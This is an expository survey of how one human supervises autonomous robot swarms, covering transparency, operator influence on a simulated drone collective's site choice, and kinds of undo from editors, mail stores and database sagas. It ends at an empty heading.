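# Undo controls and supplementary information in human supervision of autonomous groups

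## Supervising a group of autonomous machines

In human supervision of autonomous groups, one person oversees many machines that mostly decide and act for themselves. The machines may be drones, ground robots or software agents. The person occasionally sends a command, when the group seems to be heading for a bad decision or the goal has changed. Supervision is difficult because the person often cannot tell how a command affected the group and often has no way to undo it.

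Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, had one operator supervise four collectives of 200 simulated drones each. A collective, which many researchers call a swarm, is a large group of simple robots that decides and acts through local exchanges, with no robot in charge. Each collective had to find the best site within range of its base, or hub, and move there, and the operator could influence its choice. If the operator mistakenly tells a collective to abandon the best site, the command appears in a log at once, but its effect is much harder to see. Drones receive commands only inside the hub, so those out flying carry on as before. Those that receive the command go back to exploring, which many of the others were already doing. Following a single drone therefore won't reveal the mistake. The operator can only see total support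 for the best site fall, which could also have happened without any command.

The operator's job is supervisory control, which means setting goals, watching and occasionally intervening while the machines steer themselves. In teleoperation, by contrast, a person flies or drives a machine remotely. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, expected military operators to move from teleoperating aircraft to supervising several robots at once.

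Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) point out in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that automation often turns the person into a supervisor rather than removing them from the work, and that decades of research have shown that monitoring a machine can add considerable complexity. Their example of an easy case is the autopilot. A pilot sets heading and altitude much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, because the autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily verify. A supervisor cannot easily verify what a collective of 200 drones is doing while it is in the middle of a decision.

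*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of the field, gives three reasons to keep an operator even when the group can run itself. The operator may notice shortcomings in the autonomy and make up for them, may have information that the robots lack, and may need to pass on a change in the mission's goals. The second reason applied in an experiment in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), where operators used a tablet to guide a swarm's search for a target by marking hazardous cells on the map that the robots had no way of knowing about.

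### Why a group is harder to supervise than one robot

A collective ought to be easy to supervise in one respect, because adding robots need not add work for the operator. Kolling and colleagues compare ways of controlling robots by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, *n*. If the robots work independently and the operator attends to each in turn, effort grows in proportion to *n*, written O(*n*). If the robots depend on one another and the operator must coordinate them, as when several remotely controlled robots push one box, effort grows faster than *n*. If the robots coordinate themselves, the operator can treat them as a single thing, and effort stays about the same, written O(1), whether there are twenty robots or two thousand. Some of this advantage disappears once the operator has to split the group or send different commands to different parts of it.

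Field trials support the idea that one person can supervise a large group of robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that this is possible. Their evidence comes from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme's last field exercise took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two trained commanders took shifts directing a mixed swarm of ground and aerial robots through a virtual-reality interface. An algorithm estimated their workload throughout and classified 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates as overload.

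That result is about workload, though, and a commander can be comfortable with the workload without knowing what a particular order did. The system was also less decentralised than a collective in the strict sense. A central dispatcher turned the commander's orders into instructions for individual vehicles, and picked suitable ones nearby if the commander had not named any. A synthetic voice announced when a tactic had failed. A collective with no robot in charge has no central record of which robot is carrying out which order.

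The deeper problem is that a command affects a group's behaviour only indirectly. An operator who orders a single robot to turn left can see whether it does. The behaviour of a collective emerges from local interactions between robots, and nobody programs it directly. A command changes what some robots do, those robots affect their neighbours, and any effect on the whole group appears later. The operator then has to work backwards from that effect to the command.

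Commands also spread unevenly. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the drone task, describes a few drones that got lost when their hub moved. They may have kept exploring a site that the operator had told the collective to abandon, because they never received the message. A group can also break into fragments that have no contact with each other, which Kolling and colleagues treat as a particular concern.

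The link between the group and the operator also makes supervision harder. From the literature up to 2015, Kolling and colleagues conclude that swarms have less bandwidth than other kinds of system, longer delays, and messages that are more often out of step with one another. Even the DARPA robots, which used a mobile-phone network, periodically lost contact because they needed line of sight to the base station. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) found that delay impaired operators' ability to find targets with a swarm in a search task, although a display that predicted the swarm's movement helped to remove the effect. A swarm may also need time to settle after one command before the operator issues another, a problem for which the same study introduced the term "neglect benevolence". Because of delay and settling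 time, an operator who sees nothing happen cannot easily tell whether a command has failed or is still taking effect.

Showing the operator everything does not help much. *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021) warns that a robot swarm is likely to generate more information than any one operator can take in, even a highly skilled person such as a video gamer.

### Situation awareness and transparency

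Researchers who study how people work with machines use two terms for what the operator needs, one describing the person's knowledge and the other describing the system.

Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of a changing situation. The standard account is Mica Endsley's, from 1995, and Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, summarise its three levels:

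- perception of the basic elements of the situation;
- comprehension of what those elements mean when taken together;
- projection of what will happen in the near future.

In the drone task, an operator with the first level knows which collectives are investigating a given site. With the second, the operator knows which collective has majority support for it, and with the third, whether that support is about to fall. An operator could have all three levels and still not know whether their own command is causing support to fall.

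Transparency is, roughly, how well a system lets its operator understand what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. There is little agreement on a more precise definition. In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021) say that writers on explainable AI widely use the word but define it poorly.

Chen and colleagues treat transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts the information an interface should provide into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent takes into account. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, including the likelihood of success and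 the uncertainty of the forecast. For a drone collective, level 1 might be a label showing that the group favours site 8, level 2 the ratings that put site 8 ahead, and level 3 an estimate of how soon the group will commit to it.

The SAT levels deliberately resemble Endsley's, but they work differently. Endsley's levels of situation awareness are cumulative, since a person projects the future from an understanding of the present. The SAT levels are separate aspects of transparency, and an operator may not need all of them. An operator short of time might decide well enough from the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning in between. Chen and colleagues hope transparency will help operators decide better when to accept the agent's plan and when to override it. They do not expect it to raise trust as such, since an operator ought to trust an agent less if the added information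 reveals that it is unreliable.

The SAT model came out of work on agents in general. Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams (2019), in *Transparency*, examined swarms and noted that earlier research on transparency in swarms had assumed perfect communication. They define transparency as the principle of providing easily usable information in an exchange between human operators and collectives, to promote comprehension of intent, roles, interactions, performance, future plans and reasoning processes. Much of this list matches the one in the SAT model, but it adds roles (for instance, who decides and who only gathers information) and interactions, so operators must also understand their own part in the system.

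Lyons had drawn a similar distinction some years earlier. "Robot-to-human" transparency is information about the robot and its world, including its purpose, its current task, how it analyses data, and the conditions around it. For example, if a search-and-rescue robot hovers over one spot for a long time, an operator who believes it is returning to base will suspect a fault, but will leave it alone if they know it is checking a victim for signs of life. "Robot-of-human" transparency is information about the person and the teamwork, such as which tasks belong to the human, how much autonomy the robot currently has, and whether the operator seems overloaded. A notice that a collective dropped a site because the operator ordered it to would mostly belong to this second kind, since it concerns the interaction with the person.

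### Seeing and correcting one's own influence

An operator's influence here means the difference between what a group does after a command and what it would have done alone. Kolling and colleagues list the impact of the operator's inputs among the things that are hard to convey on a display. They add that researchers had hardly investigated whether people can learn to understand swarm dynamics, even with suitable feedback. The question for a designer is therefore whether operators can see their own influence on the group and correct it when it was a mistake.

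Two design strategies are meant to help operators notice and correct commands that go wrong. Supplementary information is not always on display; the operator calls it up or designers add it to the basic view, typically in a pop-up window with support figures. Undo is any control meant to reverse the effect of an earlier command. Each strategy depends partly on the other, because an operator must notice an error to have a reason to reverse it and needs a suitable control to do so.

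The pairing comes from the two analyses of the drone task, each of which ended with design guidance. In March 2020, Roundtree and colleagues published eleven recommendations for displays. The first is to provide detailed supplemental information, for example through pop-up windows. Two others concern the operator's influence more directly. One is to indicate whether a command is still active or complete. The other is to make the figures match what operators expect, so that a site shows zero support once the operator has told the collective to abandon it.

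In September 2020 Roundtree and colleagues added seven items to this guidance, mostly about controls and decision algorithms. The third is to provide controls that can undo negative influence, "such as cancel assignment". The interface already had a button with that name, but it worked only for the command to abandon a site. In the text around the list, they single out this command as one that can interfere with completing the task. The list also includes measures to prevent mistakes, such as limiting how many times an operator can issue certain commands.

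The experiments compared two displays and two decision algorithms. Both displays included the pop-up windows and the cancel button, so no participants worked without them, and the results cannot show how much either strategy helped.

It is also unclear whether undo belongs to transparency. Hepworth and colleagues place interpretability, explainability and predictability under transparency, and all three concern what a person can find out about the system. The SAT definition is likewise about comprehension. On this narrow view, undo is not part of transparency, because a button that reverses a command gives the operator control over the group but no information.

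Undo is relevant to transparency only on a broader view that includes directability, the operator's ability to steer the system. Chen and colleagues mention such a view alongside their own model. It describes transparency by four properties: a shared frame of reference for operator and machine, directability, room to adapt to changes, and the chance to compare several solutions in a "what if" mode. The two analyses of the drone task differ on directability. The March paper, which recommends pop-up windows, lists five factors that bear directly on transparency, and directability is not among them. The September paper, which recommends undo, includes it among seven, but ranks it below explainability, usability and performance because it has few connections to the other factors on the paper's map of transparency.

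## How an operator's command changes a group's decision

In the drone task, each collective solves a best-of-*n* problem, in which it must find and agree on the best of *n* options, here sites on a map. Roundtree and colleagues compare this to a bee colony choosing a new home. Part of the colony waits on a branch while scouts search the area. The scouts return and debate what they found, and the bees fly to the chosen site once the scouts reach a consensus. In the simulation, the hub takes the place of the branch. Each collective had to choose and move twice, searching up to 500 metres from its hub's current location.

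In *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020), the four hubs started 600 metres apart in a square, so their search areas overlapped. Sites lay 150, 250 or 350 metres from a hub and had values between 0.7 and 1.0, which the drones measured with an error of 10%. In an easy decision the best site was the nearest one, and in a hard decision it was the furthest. Part of the operator's job was to prevent two collectives from choosing the same site. If they did, the first to arrive kept it and the other went back to its old hub.

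### How the drones decide

A drone is always in one of four states:

- uncommitted: it explores, or waits in the hub, where other drones can recruit it;
- favouring: it supports a site, flies back now and then to reassess it, and recruits for it in the hub;
- committed: it treats the choice as settled and commits other drones that it meets;
- executing: it flies to the chosen site.

The collective commits to a site when 30% of its drones (60 of 200) favour it, and moves when support reaches 50% (100 drones).

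Sites gain support through recruitment. In the simplest version of the model, an uncommitted drone in the hub joins a site's supporters with probability *v* × *s* / 200, where *v* is the site's value and *s* is the number of drones that already support it, so popular sites gain support faster. Through inhibition, supporters of rival sites can make a drone give up its own site, with a probability calculated by summing *v* × *s* / 200 over all the rivals. Drones also drop sites spontaneously, more often if the value is low.

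Each drone records the last 15 messages it received in the hub rather than counting supporters across the whole collective. It detects a quorum (enough support to act on) only if all 15 came from drones that are in the same state and back the same site. If 90% of messages favour a site, the chance that 15 in a row all do is about 21%, and if 80% do, it is under 4%. The 30% and 50% thresholds are therefore probably best read as approximate.

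Sites close to the hub have an advantage because drones find them and return from them sooner, which leaves more time to recruit. Cody and colleagues built the consensus model by adding two corrections for this bias to an existing bee-inspired model. Drones that return from a nearby site wait before they recruit at full strength, so that drones from distant sites can catch up. Supporters of more distant sites also recruit and inhibit at a higher rate. If the nearest possible site is 150 metres away, supporters of a site at 300 metres try to recruit twice as often. In simulations without an operator, the original model picked the best site in 7% of hard decisions and the consensus model in 64%. But the consensus model took an average of 4.8 minutes per decision, compared with 2.5 for the original.

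The baseline model has no recruitment or inhibition. Its drones still explore and assess sites, but the operator has to build support for a site and make the final choice.

### What the three commands do

The operator can send a collective three commands:

- *Investigate* moves ten uncommitted drones, 5% of the collective, into the favouring state for a chosen site. The operator can repeat it to add ten more each time.
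- *Abandon* returns the site's supporters in the hub to the uncommitted state and makes the collective ignore that site from then on. One command is enough, and it is the only kind that the operator can cancel.
- *Decide* ends the choice. It commits two drones to the site, and those two commit others on contact. The interface accepts it only if at least 30% of the collective already favours the site, and the operator cannot influence the choice afterwards.

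Suppose that 30 of the 200 drones favour a site and the operator wants the collective to move there. If nothing else changed, three investigate commands would raise support to 60, enough for the collective to commit, and seven would raise it to 100, enough for it to move. This estimate is roughly right for the baseline model, where the operator could also stop at 60 and send a decide command.

It is wrong for the consensus model, because the ten new supporters start recruiting. A simplified calculation illustrates the difference. It assumes that the site has a value of 1 and no rivals, that distance has no effect, and that every uncommitted drone has one chance to join in each round, with the probability given above. The table compares the number of supporters in a collective left alone with the number in one that receives a single investigate command at the start.

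| | No command | One investigate command |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 40 |
| After round 1 | 56 | 72 |
| After round 2 | 96 | 118 |
| After round 3 | 146 | 166 |

With one command, the number of supporters now passes 60 after the first round and 100 after the second. The command changed ten drones directly, but two rounds later the difference between the two collectives is 22 supporters. The gap then begins to close because both collectives are approaching full support. Growth in the real simulation is slower and less regular because drones leave the hub, drop sites and meet rivals.

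Recruitment also makes it hard to tell what the command changed. Without the command, the collective just misses each threshold and crosses it one round later. An operator who sends the command and watches support climb from 30 to 118 may well conclude that the command made the collective move, when it only made the move happen sooner. If a rival site had been close behind, the same ten drones might have changed the outcome. The operator cannot tell these cases apart because the display does not show what would have happened without the command.

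The command log marks an investigate command as complete once ten drones have acknowledged it, so it leaves out the drones those ten later recruit. Cody and colleagues suspect that operators using the abstract display sometimes repeated commands because they could not see an immediate effect. In the consensus model, a needless repeat adds ten more recruiters.

An abandon command also has side effects. Because supporters of rival sites inhibit each other, ruling out one site can promote another, even if the operator did not intend it. Suppose 60 drones favour site A, which has a value of 1, and 40 favour site B, which has a value of 0.8. By the formula above, B's supporters give up with a probability of 0.30 at each encounter, and A's with a probability of 0.16. If the operator bars site A, B's supporters no longer face any opposition and have more uncommitted drones to recruit.

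### How much influence an operator should have

Since the effect of even a small operator input can grow, a designer has to decide how much influence the operator should have. In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) argue against giving the operator full authority. A swarm tolerates faults because it does not depend on any single robot, and an operator who can overrule all of them becomes a single point of failure. They recommend shared control, in which the swarm weighs the operator's input against what the robots find.

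In one example, a hub has to move because of a threat the robots cannot sense. The operator places a beacon, a virtual marker that attracts robots, on the safe side of the map. If the beacon is too strong, the robots search only near it and settle for a poor site there. If it is too weak, they may choose an excellent site inside the danger area.

The argument for limiting an operator's influence over a swarm depends on how well the swarm does alone. Crandall and colleagues simulated 100 robots without an operator in ten environments, 30 times each. In the environment where the robots did best, 99.5% of them committed to the best site. In two others, an adequate site was near the hub and the best ones were further away, near traps and obstacles. Only 8.8% and 3.3% of the robots committed to the best site there, and about 70% committed to a worse one. An operator could help in those two environments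 but could add little where the robots already did best. Crandall and colleagues therefore limited the influence of their beacons. Robots may ignore a beacon, it expires after a while, and the operator must wait before placing another. They did not test these limits with operators, and their curves relating influence to fault tolerance are hypothetical.

Three of the same researchers, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, later tested the idea in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (2019). They use "influence" to mean how far the controls let an operator dictate what the robots do, not the effect of a particular command. They expected the best results when the operator had enough influence to help but not so much as to override the swarm.

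The first experiments used simulated operators and two kinds of beacon. The weaker kind attracted only robots that were already exploring nearby. The stronger kind also sent robots out of the hub towards the beacon, and those robots ignored any site outside the beacon's radius. A simulated operator who kept placing strong beacons could make the swarm choose any site, however bad. With weak beacons, the swarm chose the best site more often despite the operator. In another environment, traps that the operator did not know about surrounded the best site. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with weak beacons and at least 80% with strong ones.

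Ashcraft and colleagues then wrote software to moderate the operator's influence automatically. It let a beacon call only one to five robots out of the hub in a given direction until robots already sent that way had returned. This worked well with simulated operators. With an operator that always kept to its initial information, the swarm reached the best site in 47 of 90 runs with the moderator, compared with 30 and 31 at the two unmoderated levels. With an operator that updated its information from the robots' reports, the swarm reached the best site in 57 runs with the moderator, compared with 41 and 38 without it.

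The user study had 36 participants and a swarm of 100 robots. All participants used the stronger type of beacon. A third could have eight beacons in place at once (high influence), a third could have one (low influence), and a third could have one with the moderator switched on. Each participant did three runs of about 16 minutes each, one with accurate site information, one with some sites missing from the display (always including the best), and one with most or all site values wrong. The table gives the number of runs in which the swarm chose the best site.

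| Influence | Accurate | Sites missing | Values wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 25 of 36 |
| Low | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 22 of 36 |
| Moderated | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 18 of 36 |

Without an operator, the swarm chose the best site in 34% of 300 simulations of the same environments, so people helped on the whole. But the moderator did worst overall, and high influence did best with bad information, where it had looked most dangerous in theory. This is probably because people are less stubborn than the simulated operator. Those with eight beacons used them to explore and check the information on the display. With accurate information there was little to check, and in four of the 12 high-influence runs the swarm failed to settle on any site in time. Ashcraft and colleagues had seen operators prevent agreement by placing beacons too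 persistently.

The groups were small, and the level of influence had no statistically significant effect by itself. Its effect depended on the quality of the information. Between influence levels tested with the same information, the only significant difference was that high influence outperformed the moderator when the site values were wrong. Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that the right level depends on the operator's skill, but they did not compare skilled with unskilled operators.

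Popović, Schlafly and colleagues made a comparison of that kind in *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*. Sixteen people collected treasure in a virtual city while three drones helped them watch for pursuers. The eight with little video-game experience scored highest when the drones ran themselves, while the eight experienced players did slightly better when they shared control. The difference between the two groups was significant, but the experienced players' gain from sharing control was only marginally significant. The study also used only three drones, far fewer than a collective of 200.

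The number of robots that a command affects also matters. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 32 operators guide swarms of 50 to 200 robots that collected information from scattered objects. In swarms of 100, each instruction changed about 30 robots when operators used beacons and about ten when they selected robots directly. Operators using beacons scored lower (627 points against 779), and their scores tended to fall as each instruction affected more robots (a correlation of −0.45). Beacons also affected robots that wandered past, so unintended changes probably caused some of the drop in scores.

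### Steering a group through a helper robot

Some groups, such as a flock of birds near a runway, take no commands. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (November 2026) tested whether people could steer such a group through a robot that works like a sheepdog. In virtual reality, 24 participants tried to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen within 90 seconds. The animals followed their neighbours and moved away from the robot when it came within a certain distance, more strongly the closer it was.

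Each participant controlled the helper in two ways. They either steered it directly with a joystick or chose among preset commands to circle the group to the left or right, drive it towards the pen, or stop. After a preset command, the helper computed its own path, staying outside the edge of the group to avoid scattering it. Participants penned about 20 animals with the preset commands and about ten with the joystick. They also rated their workload lower with the preset commands, at 9.66 against 11.87 on a 21-point scale.

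This doesn't show that less control is better in general, because the preset commands had herding skill built in and the software knew the exact position of every animal, which a real helper would not. Only 14 of the 24 participants preferred the preset commands, and 14 proposed mixing the two kinds of control, for instance to deal with a group that had split.

The operator acts on the group through the helper, which makes the "stop" command less effective than it sounds. The command halts the helper at once, but nearby animals may keep moving away from the helper because it is still there, and they in turn affect their neighbours.

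### Resisting mistakes and accepting corrections

A collective cannot distinguish a mistaken command from a good one because both reach the drones as the same signal. Anything that weakens the effect of mistakes will therefore tend to weaken corrections too.

*Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (Reina, Zakir and colleagues, 2022) compared inhibition between supporters of rival options with two simpler models in which individuals just copy one another's opinions. Only inhibition let the group reach a stable majority when many individuals changed their minds for reasons of their own instead of following the others. The study did not cover operators, but ten drones that switch sites on command are a similar disturbance. If 80 drones favour one site and 20 favour another of equal value, an investigate command for the second site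 raises its support to 30. Each of those 30 drones then gives up its site with a probability of 0.40 at every encounter, compared with only 0.15 for the majority's supporters. Inhibition therefore helps protect the group from an operator's mistake, but it also makes it harder for an operator to correct a mistake by the group.

Ashcraft and colleagues found that the same moderator software could help or hinder a swarm. When a stubborn simulated operator had wrong site values, the swarm succeeded in 11 of 30 runs with the moderator, compared with none of 30 under high influence. With real participants, the swarm sometimes split between two sites of similar quality, and participants using the moderator had too little influence to break the tie.

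The consensus model in the drone task may involve a milder version of the trade-off. Cody and colleagues call it more tolerant of changes in operator behaviour than the original model, because its accuracy hardly depended on how often operators sent commands. That may be because poor commands have little effect on it, or because it usually finds the best site and leaves operators less to correct.

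One way around the trade-off is to keep most commands weak and give the operator one that overrides the group. Ashcraft and colleagues noticed that their participants spent most of each run getting the swarm to settle on a site, and thought that letting them make the final choice would have saved a lot of time with little effect on which site was chosen. The decide command in the drone task gives the operator that choice. It also removes the protection against the operator's mistakes that the weaker commands leave in place. If the operator picks the wrong site, the committed drones spread the mistake through the hub, and no later command can stop them.

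## Kinds of undo and what each one restores

In the drone task, the operator can cancel only one of the three commands, and cancelling is the weakest form of undo. Someone who presses undo in a word processor expects the text to return to its previous state. Researchers developed ways to meet this expectation mainly for text and graphics editors, where only a user's actions change anything. Even for these editors, *Reflections on Undo* finds no common understanding of what undo means.

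### The simple case and how it fails

Let *s* be the state of a document and *c* a command that turns it into *c*(*s*). The undo of *c* is a second command, *u*, that leads back to the start:

*u*(*c*(*s*)) = *s*

A program can undo past commands in reverse order if it keeps a list of them with enough data to reverse each one. To reverse a deletion, for instance, it must have stored the deleted text.

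Suppose another event, *e*, happens between the command and the undo. The undo then produces *u*(*e*(*c*(*s*))). The user usually wants *e*(*s*), the state that would have resulted without the command, and the two states may differ.

For example, a bakery has a standing order for 100 kg of flour a week. Ann doubles it to 200 kg, and then Ben adds 50 kg for a new customer, making 250 kg. Ann then realises that the doubling was a mistake. Without it, the order would be 150 kg. The program could reverse her command by halving the order, by subtracting 100 kg or by setting the order back to 100 kg. Right after the doubling, all three would have given 100 kg, so each satisfies the equation above. After Ben's addition, they give 125, 150 and 100 kg, so only subtraction is right. But if Ben had instead raised the order by a tenth, to 220 kg, only halving would give the right answer, 110 kg.

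The simple method still works if the order of the two changes makes no difference, in which case mathematicians say that they commute. If *e*(*c*(*s*)) = *c*(*e*(*s*)), then

*u*(*e*(*c*(*s*))) = *u*(*c*(*e*(*s*))) = *e*(*s*),

as long as *u* also reverses *c* when *c* starts from *e*(*s*). Dix (1995), in *Moving Between Contexts*, describes this as rewriting history: the program pretends that the commands came in the other order and then undoes the last one.

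Whether two commands commute depends partly on how the program records them. Ann's change could accurately be described as "add 100" or "double". "Add 100" commutes with Ben's "add 50", but "double" doesn't, since doubling after Ben's addition would give 300 kg. Dix gives a similar example from text editing, where one action could be described as a click at a point on the screen, a press of the delete button, the deletion of the selected text or the removal of characters 573 to 597. Each description is correct at the time, but may mean something different once the window, the selection or the text has changed. The best description is arguably the one the user had in mind, but that differs between users.

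The table shows what the main kinds of undo would do in the bakery.

| Kind of undo | What happens | Weekly order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | The program reverses Ben's addition, then Ann's doubling | 100 kg |
| Selective | The program reverses the doubling and keeps Ben's addition | 150 kg |
| Global, with several users | Ann presses undo and the program reverses the latest change by anyone | 200 kg |
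| Local, with several users | Ann presses undo and the program reverses her own latest change | 150 kg |
| Return to a checkpoint | The program restores the order form saved before the doubling | 100 kg |
| Cancel | After a delivery of 250 kg, Ann ends the doubling for later weeks | 150 kg, but 100 kg too much is in the storeroom |
| Compensation | Ann also sends 100 kg back | 150 kg, and the bakery pays for the return |

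### Undoing commands in and out of order

Step-by-step undo always reverses the most recent command first. This avoids the problem of intervening events because it reverses each command in the state that command produced. To reverse an old command, however, the user must also reverse every later one, and then either lose those later commands or reissue them by hand.

*Reflections on Undo* describes the model that Archer, Conway and Schneider published in 1984 as one of the most influential formal models of undo. The model treats the user's work as a script and keeps three lists: the history of what the user did, an active script of commands currently in force, and a pending script, which most programs now call the redo list. The text editor Emacs uses another design, which adds each undo to the end of the history as a new command. Users can then undo an undo and return to any earlier state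 that the history still covers.

Selective undo reverses one earlier command and keeps those that came after it. Berlage (1994), in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects*, proposed that the program check only the command and the current state, and apply the reversal to that state "if that is meaningful". Berlage argues that this is more natural for users, who do not have to think about the history.

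Prakash and Knister (1994), in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, show what can go wrong if a program simply runs a stored inverse. A user doubles the radius of a circle from 6 to 12, and then someone sets it to 4. If the program undoes the doubling by halving the radius, the result is 2, a size that the circle never had. They wanted undo to produce the state that would have existed without the command, and built a method around that goal. The designer of the program has to supply three functions. One finds the inverse of a command, one checks whether two neighbouring commands conflict, and one swaps two commands that do not, adjusting them so that the result stays the same. The method then has four steps:

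1. Copy the history from the unwanted command onwards.
2. Swap the unwanted command with the one after it, and repeat until it reaches the end.
3. If it conflicts with a command that somebody has already undone, remove that command and its reversal from the copy and continue. If it conflicts with any other command, stop and report the conflict.
4. Carry out the inverse of the unwanted command in its adjusted form.

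The adjustment matters most in text. If one user inserts an *x* at position 4 of "abcd" and another then inserts a *y* at the start, the text becomes "yabcxd". The plain inverse of the first command deletes the character at position 4, which is now the *c*. After the swap, the inverse deletes the *x* at position 5. In the bakery, the method gives 150 kg if the program recorded Ann's command as "add 100". If it recorded "double", the two commands conflict, and the program won't undo hers until someone undoes Ben's.

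Deciding what counts as a conflict was difficult in practice. Prakash and Knister put their method into DistEdit, a toolkit for building shared text editors, and at first treated any changes to neighbouring characters as conflicting. If one user deleted a run of characters one by one and another then typed next to the gap, the first user could not recover any of them, because the last deletion conflicted with the new text and each earlier deletion conflicted with the next. When they relaxed the rule, a user who deleted *b* and *c* from "abcd" and then undid both deletions could end up with "acbd". They solved this by storing the exact point of insertion or deletion with every command. When conflicts remained, DistEdit notified the user and moved on to the next older command.

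It is harder to tell whether a command conflicts with a decision that somebody made because of it. In one of Prakash and Knister's examples, a user changes the abstract of a paper, and a second user reads it and then edits another part. The program can restore the old abstract without touching the second edit, but that edit may no longer make sense. Prakash and Knister agree with Abowd and Dix's suggested principle that a program should not block an undo that the user could achieve by ordinary editing. The second user's edit therefore stays, even if they would never have made it without the first. Likewise, Ben may have added his 50 kg only because the larger order earned a discount. In that case, even *e*(*s*) is not what would have happened without Ann's command. This problem is normal with a collective, because what the robots do after a command depends on it.

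### Undo when several people act

When several people work on the same document, "undo the last command" becomes ambiguous. Global undo reverses the latest change by anyone, and local undo reverses the latest change by the person who pressed the button. Dix says users expect local undo in all but the most tightly coordinated editors. Local undo is harder to build because it is a form of selective undo, where other people's commands may have come after the one being reversed.

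DistEdit offered both, and its developers found global undo often confusing. Users rarely knew what the latest change was, and it might be in a part of the document they couldn't see. If two people acted at the same moment, their computers might record the changes in different orders. Global undo made sense mainly when the whole group wanted to discard its recent work, or when everyone was looking at the same part and taking turns to edit.

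These methods were slow to reach ordinary users. Weihai Yu, who added selective undo to a shared editing system in Emacs, wrote that collaborative editors still lacked practical support for it after nearly three decades of research and development.

Part of the difficulty is that no algorithm can settle what every user means. In *Giving undo attention*, Abowd and Dix (1992) combined a formal model of shared undo with an analysis of how users understand it. They concluded that designers should treat undo as a user's intention to support rather than a system command to implement. Dix later explained in *Undo and History* that the formal analysis had confirmed that some "nasty cases" would always remain, and that design should therefore help users put things right themselves. For the bakery, that could mean showing Ann who changed the order and by how much, so that she can work out the right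 figure and type it in without a special reversing command.

### Rewind, repair, replay

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the whole state. Restoring one requires no inverse commands, and it works even if nobody knows which command did the damage. However, it erases every change made since the copy was saved. If Ann restores the old order form, Ben's addition disappears, along with any unrelated change, such as a new delivery address.

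Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, describe a way to go back without losing this later work. Their operators are the people who run computer services, and their prototype was an e-mail store. The system records users' requests before they reach the store, for example a request to deliver or delete a message. If an operator makes a mistake, recovery takes three steps:

- rewind: the system returns all stored data to its state at an earlier time;
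- repair: the operator makes whatever changes will prevent the problem, such as correcting a faulty setting;
- replay: the system runs the users' recorded requests again on the repaired store.

In the bakery, the program would restore the order of 100 kg, remove Ann's doubling, and replay Ben's request to add 50 kg, which gives 150 kg. If Ben had asked for a tenth more instead, the replay would give 110 kg. The method never needs the inverse of Ann's command, because it starts from *s* and applies *e*. The log must record what people asked for, not just the results. If it contained "the order is now 250 kg" instead of "add 50", the replay would bring the mistake back.

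Replay can contradict what people outside the system have already seen. Suppose a faulty filter lets a harmful message through, and a user reads it before the operator rewinds the mail store and corrects the filter. During the replay, the filter blocks the message, so it vanishes from the user's inbox. The system can restore its own data, but it can't erase the user's memory of the message or take back any reply the user has sent. Brown and Patterson's system therefore tracks inconsistencies that users could notice and compensates for them. A mail system might compensate for the incomplete undo by giving the user more information, such as a note explaining why the message is gone.

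The prototype recorded all these requests while slowing the e-mail service only a little, and a single disk could hold days or weeks of the log. But because replay treats the requests as fixed, it cannot show what users would have asked for if they had seen the repaired system from the start.

### When the earlier state cannot come back

None of these methods can reverse a delivery that has already happened. After the delivery, Ann can cancel the doubling, which affects only later weeks, or compensate by taking a new action that offsets the old one. Sending 100 kg back leaves the right amount in the storeroom, but it doesn't fully restore the earlier situation, because the bakery has paid for the return and the supplier may have turned another customer away.

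The textbook *Human-Computer Interaction* makes the same distinction in terms of error recovery. Backward recovery tries to return to an earlier state, while forward recovery accepts the present state and works from there towards the desired one. For example, if a sneeze knocks down a house of cards, the builder can only recover forward, by rebuilding it.

Compensation has a precise form in databases. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, were trying to solve a problem with long transactions, which tie up parts of a database and delay shorter ones. They proposed to split a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and to let other transactions run in between. Each step *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ takes effect at once, and has a compensating transaction *C*₁, *C*₂, … in case the saga cannot finish. If it fails after step *j*, the database carries out

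*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

Suppose Ann's larger order involves three steps: ordering the flour, hiring a second van and renting storage. If there is no storage to rent, the program cancels the van and then reduces the order. It doesn't undo what others did in the meantime, so if Ben has already added his 50 kg, his addition stays. It also doesn't hide the steps it reverses, so another program may have read the larger order and acted on it before it was reduced.

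The guarantee also holds only if someone has written a suitable compensating transaction for every step in advance. That is feasible for a booking, which the bakery can cancel, but not for a step whose consequences nobody can offset.

### An experiment with three kinds of undo

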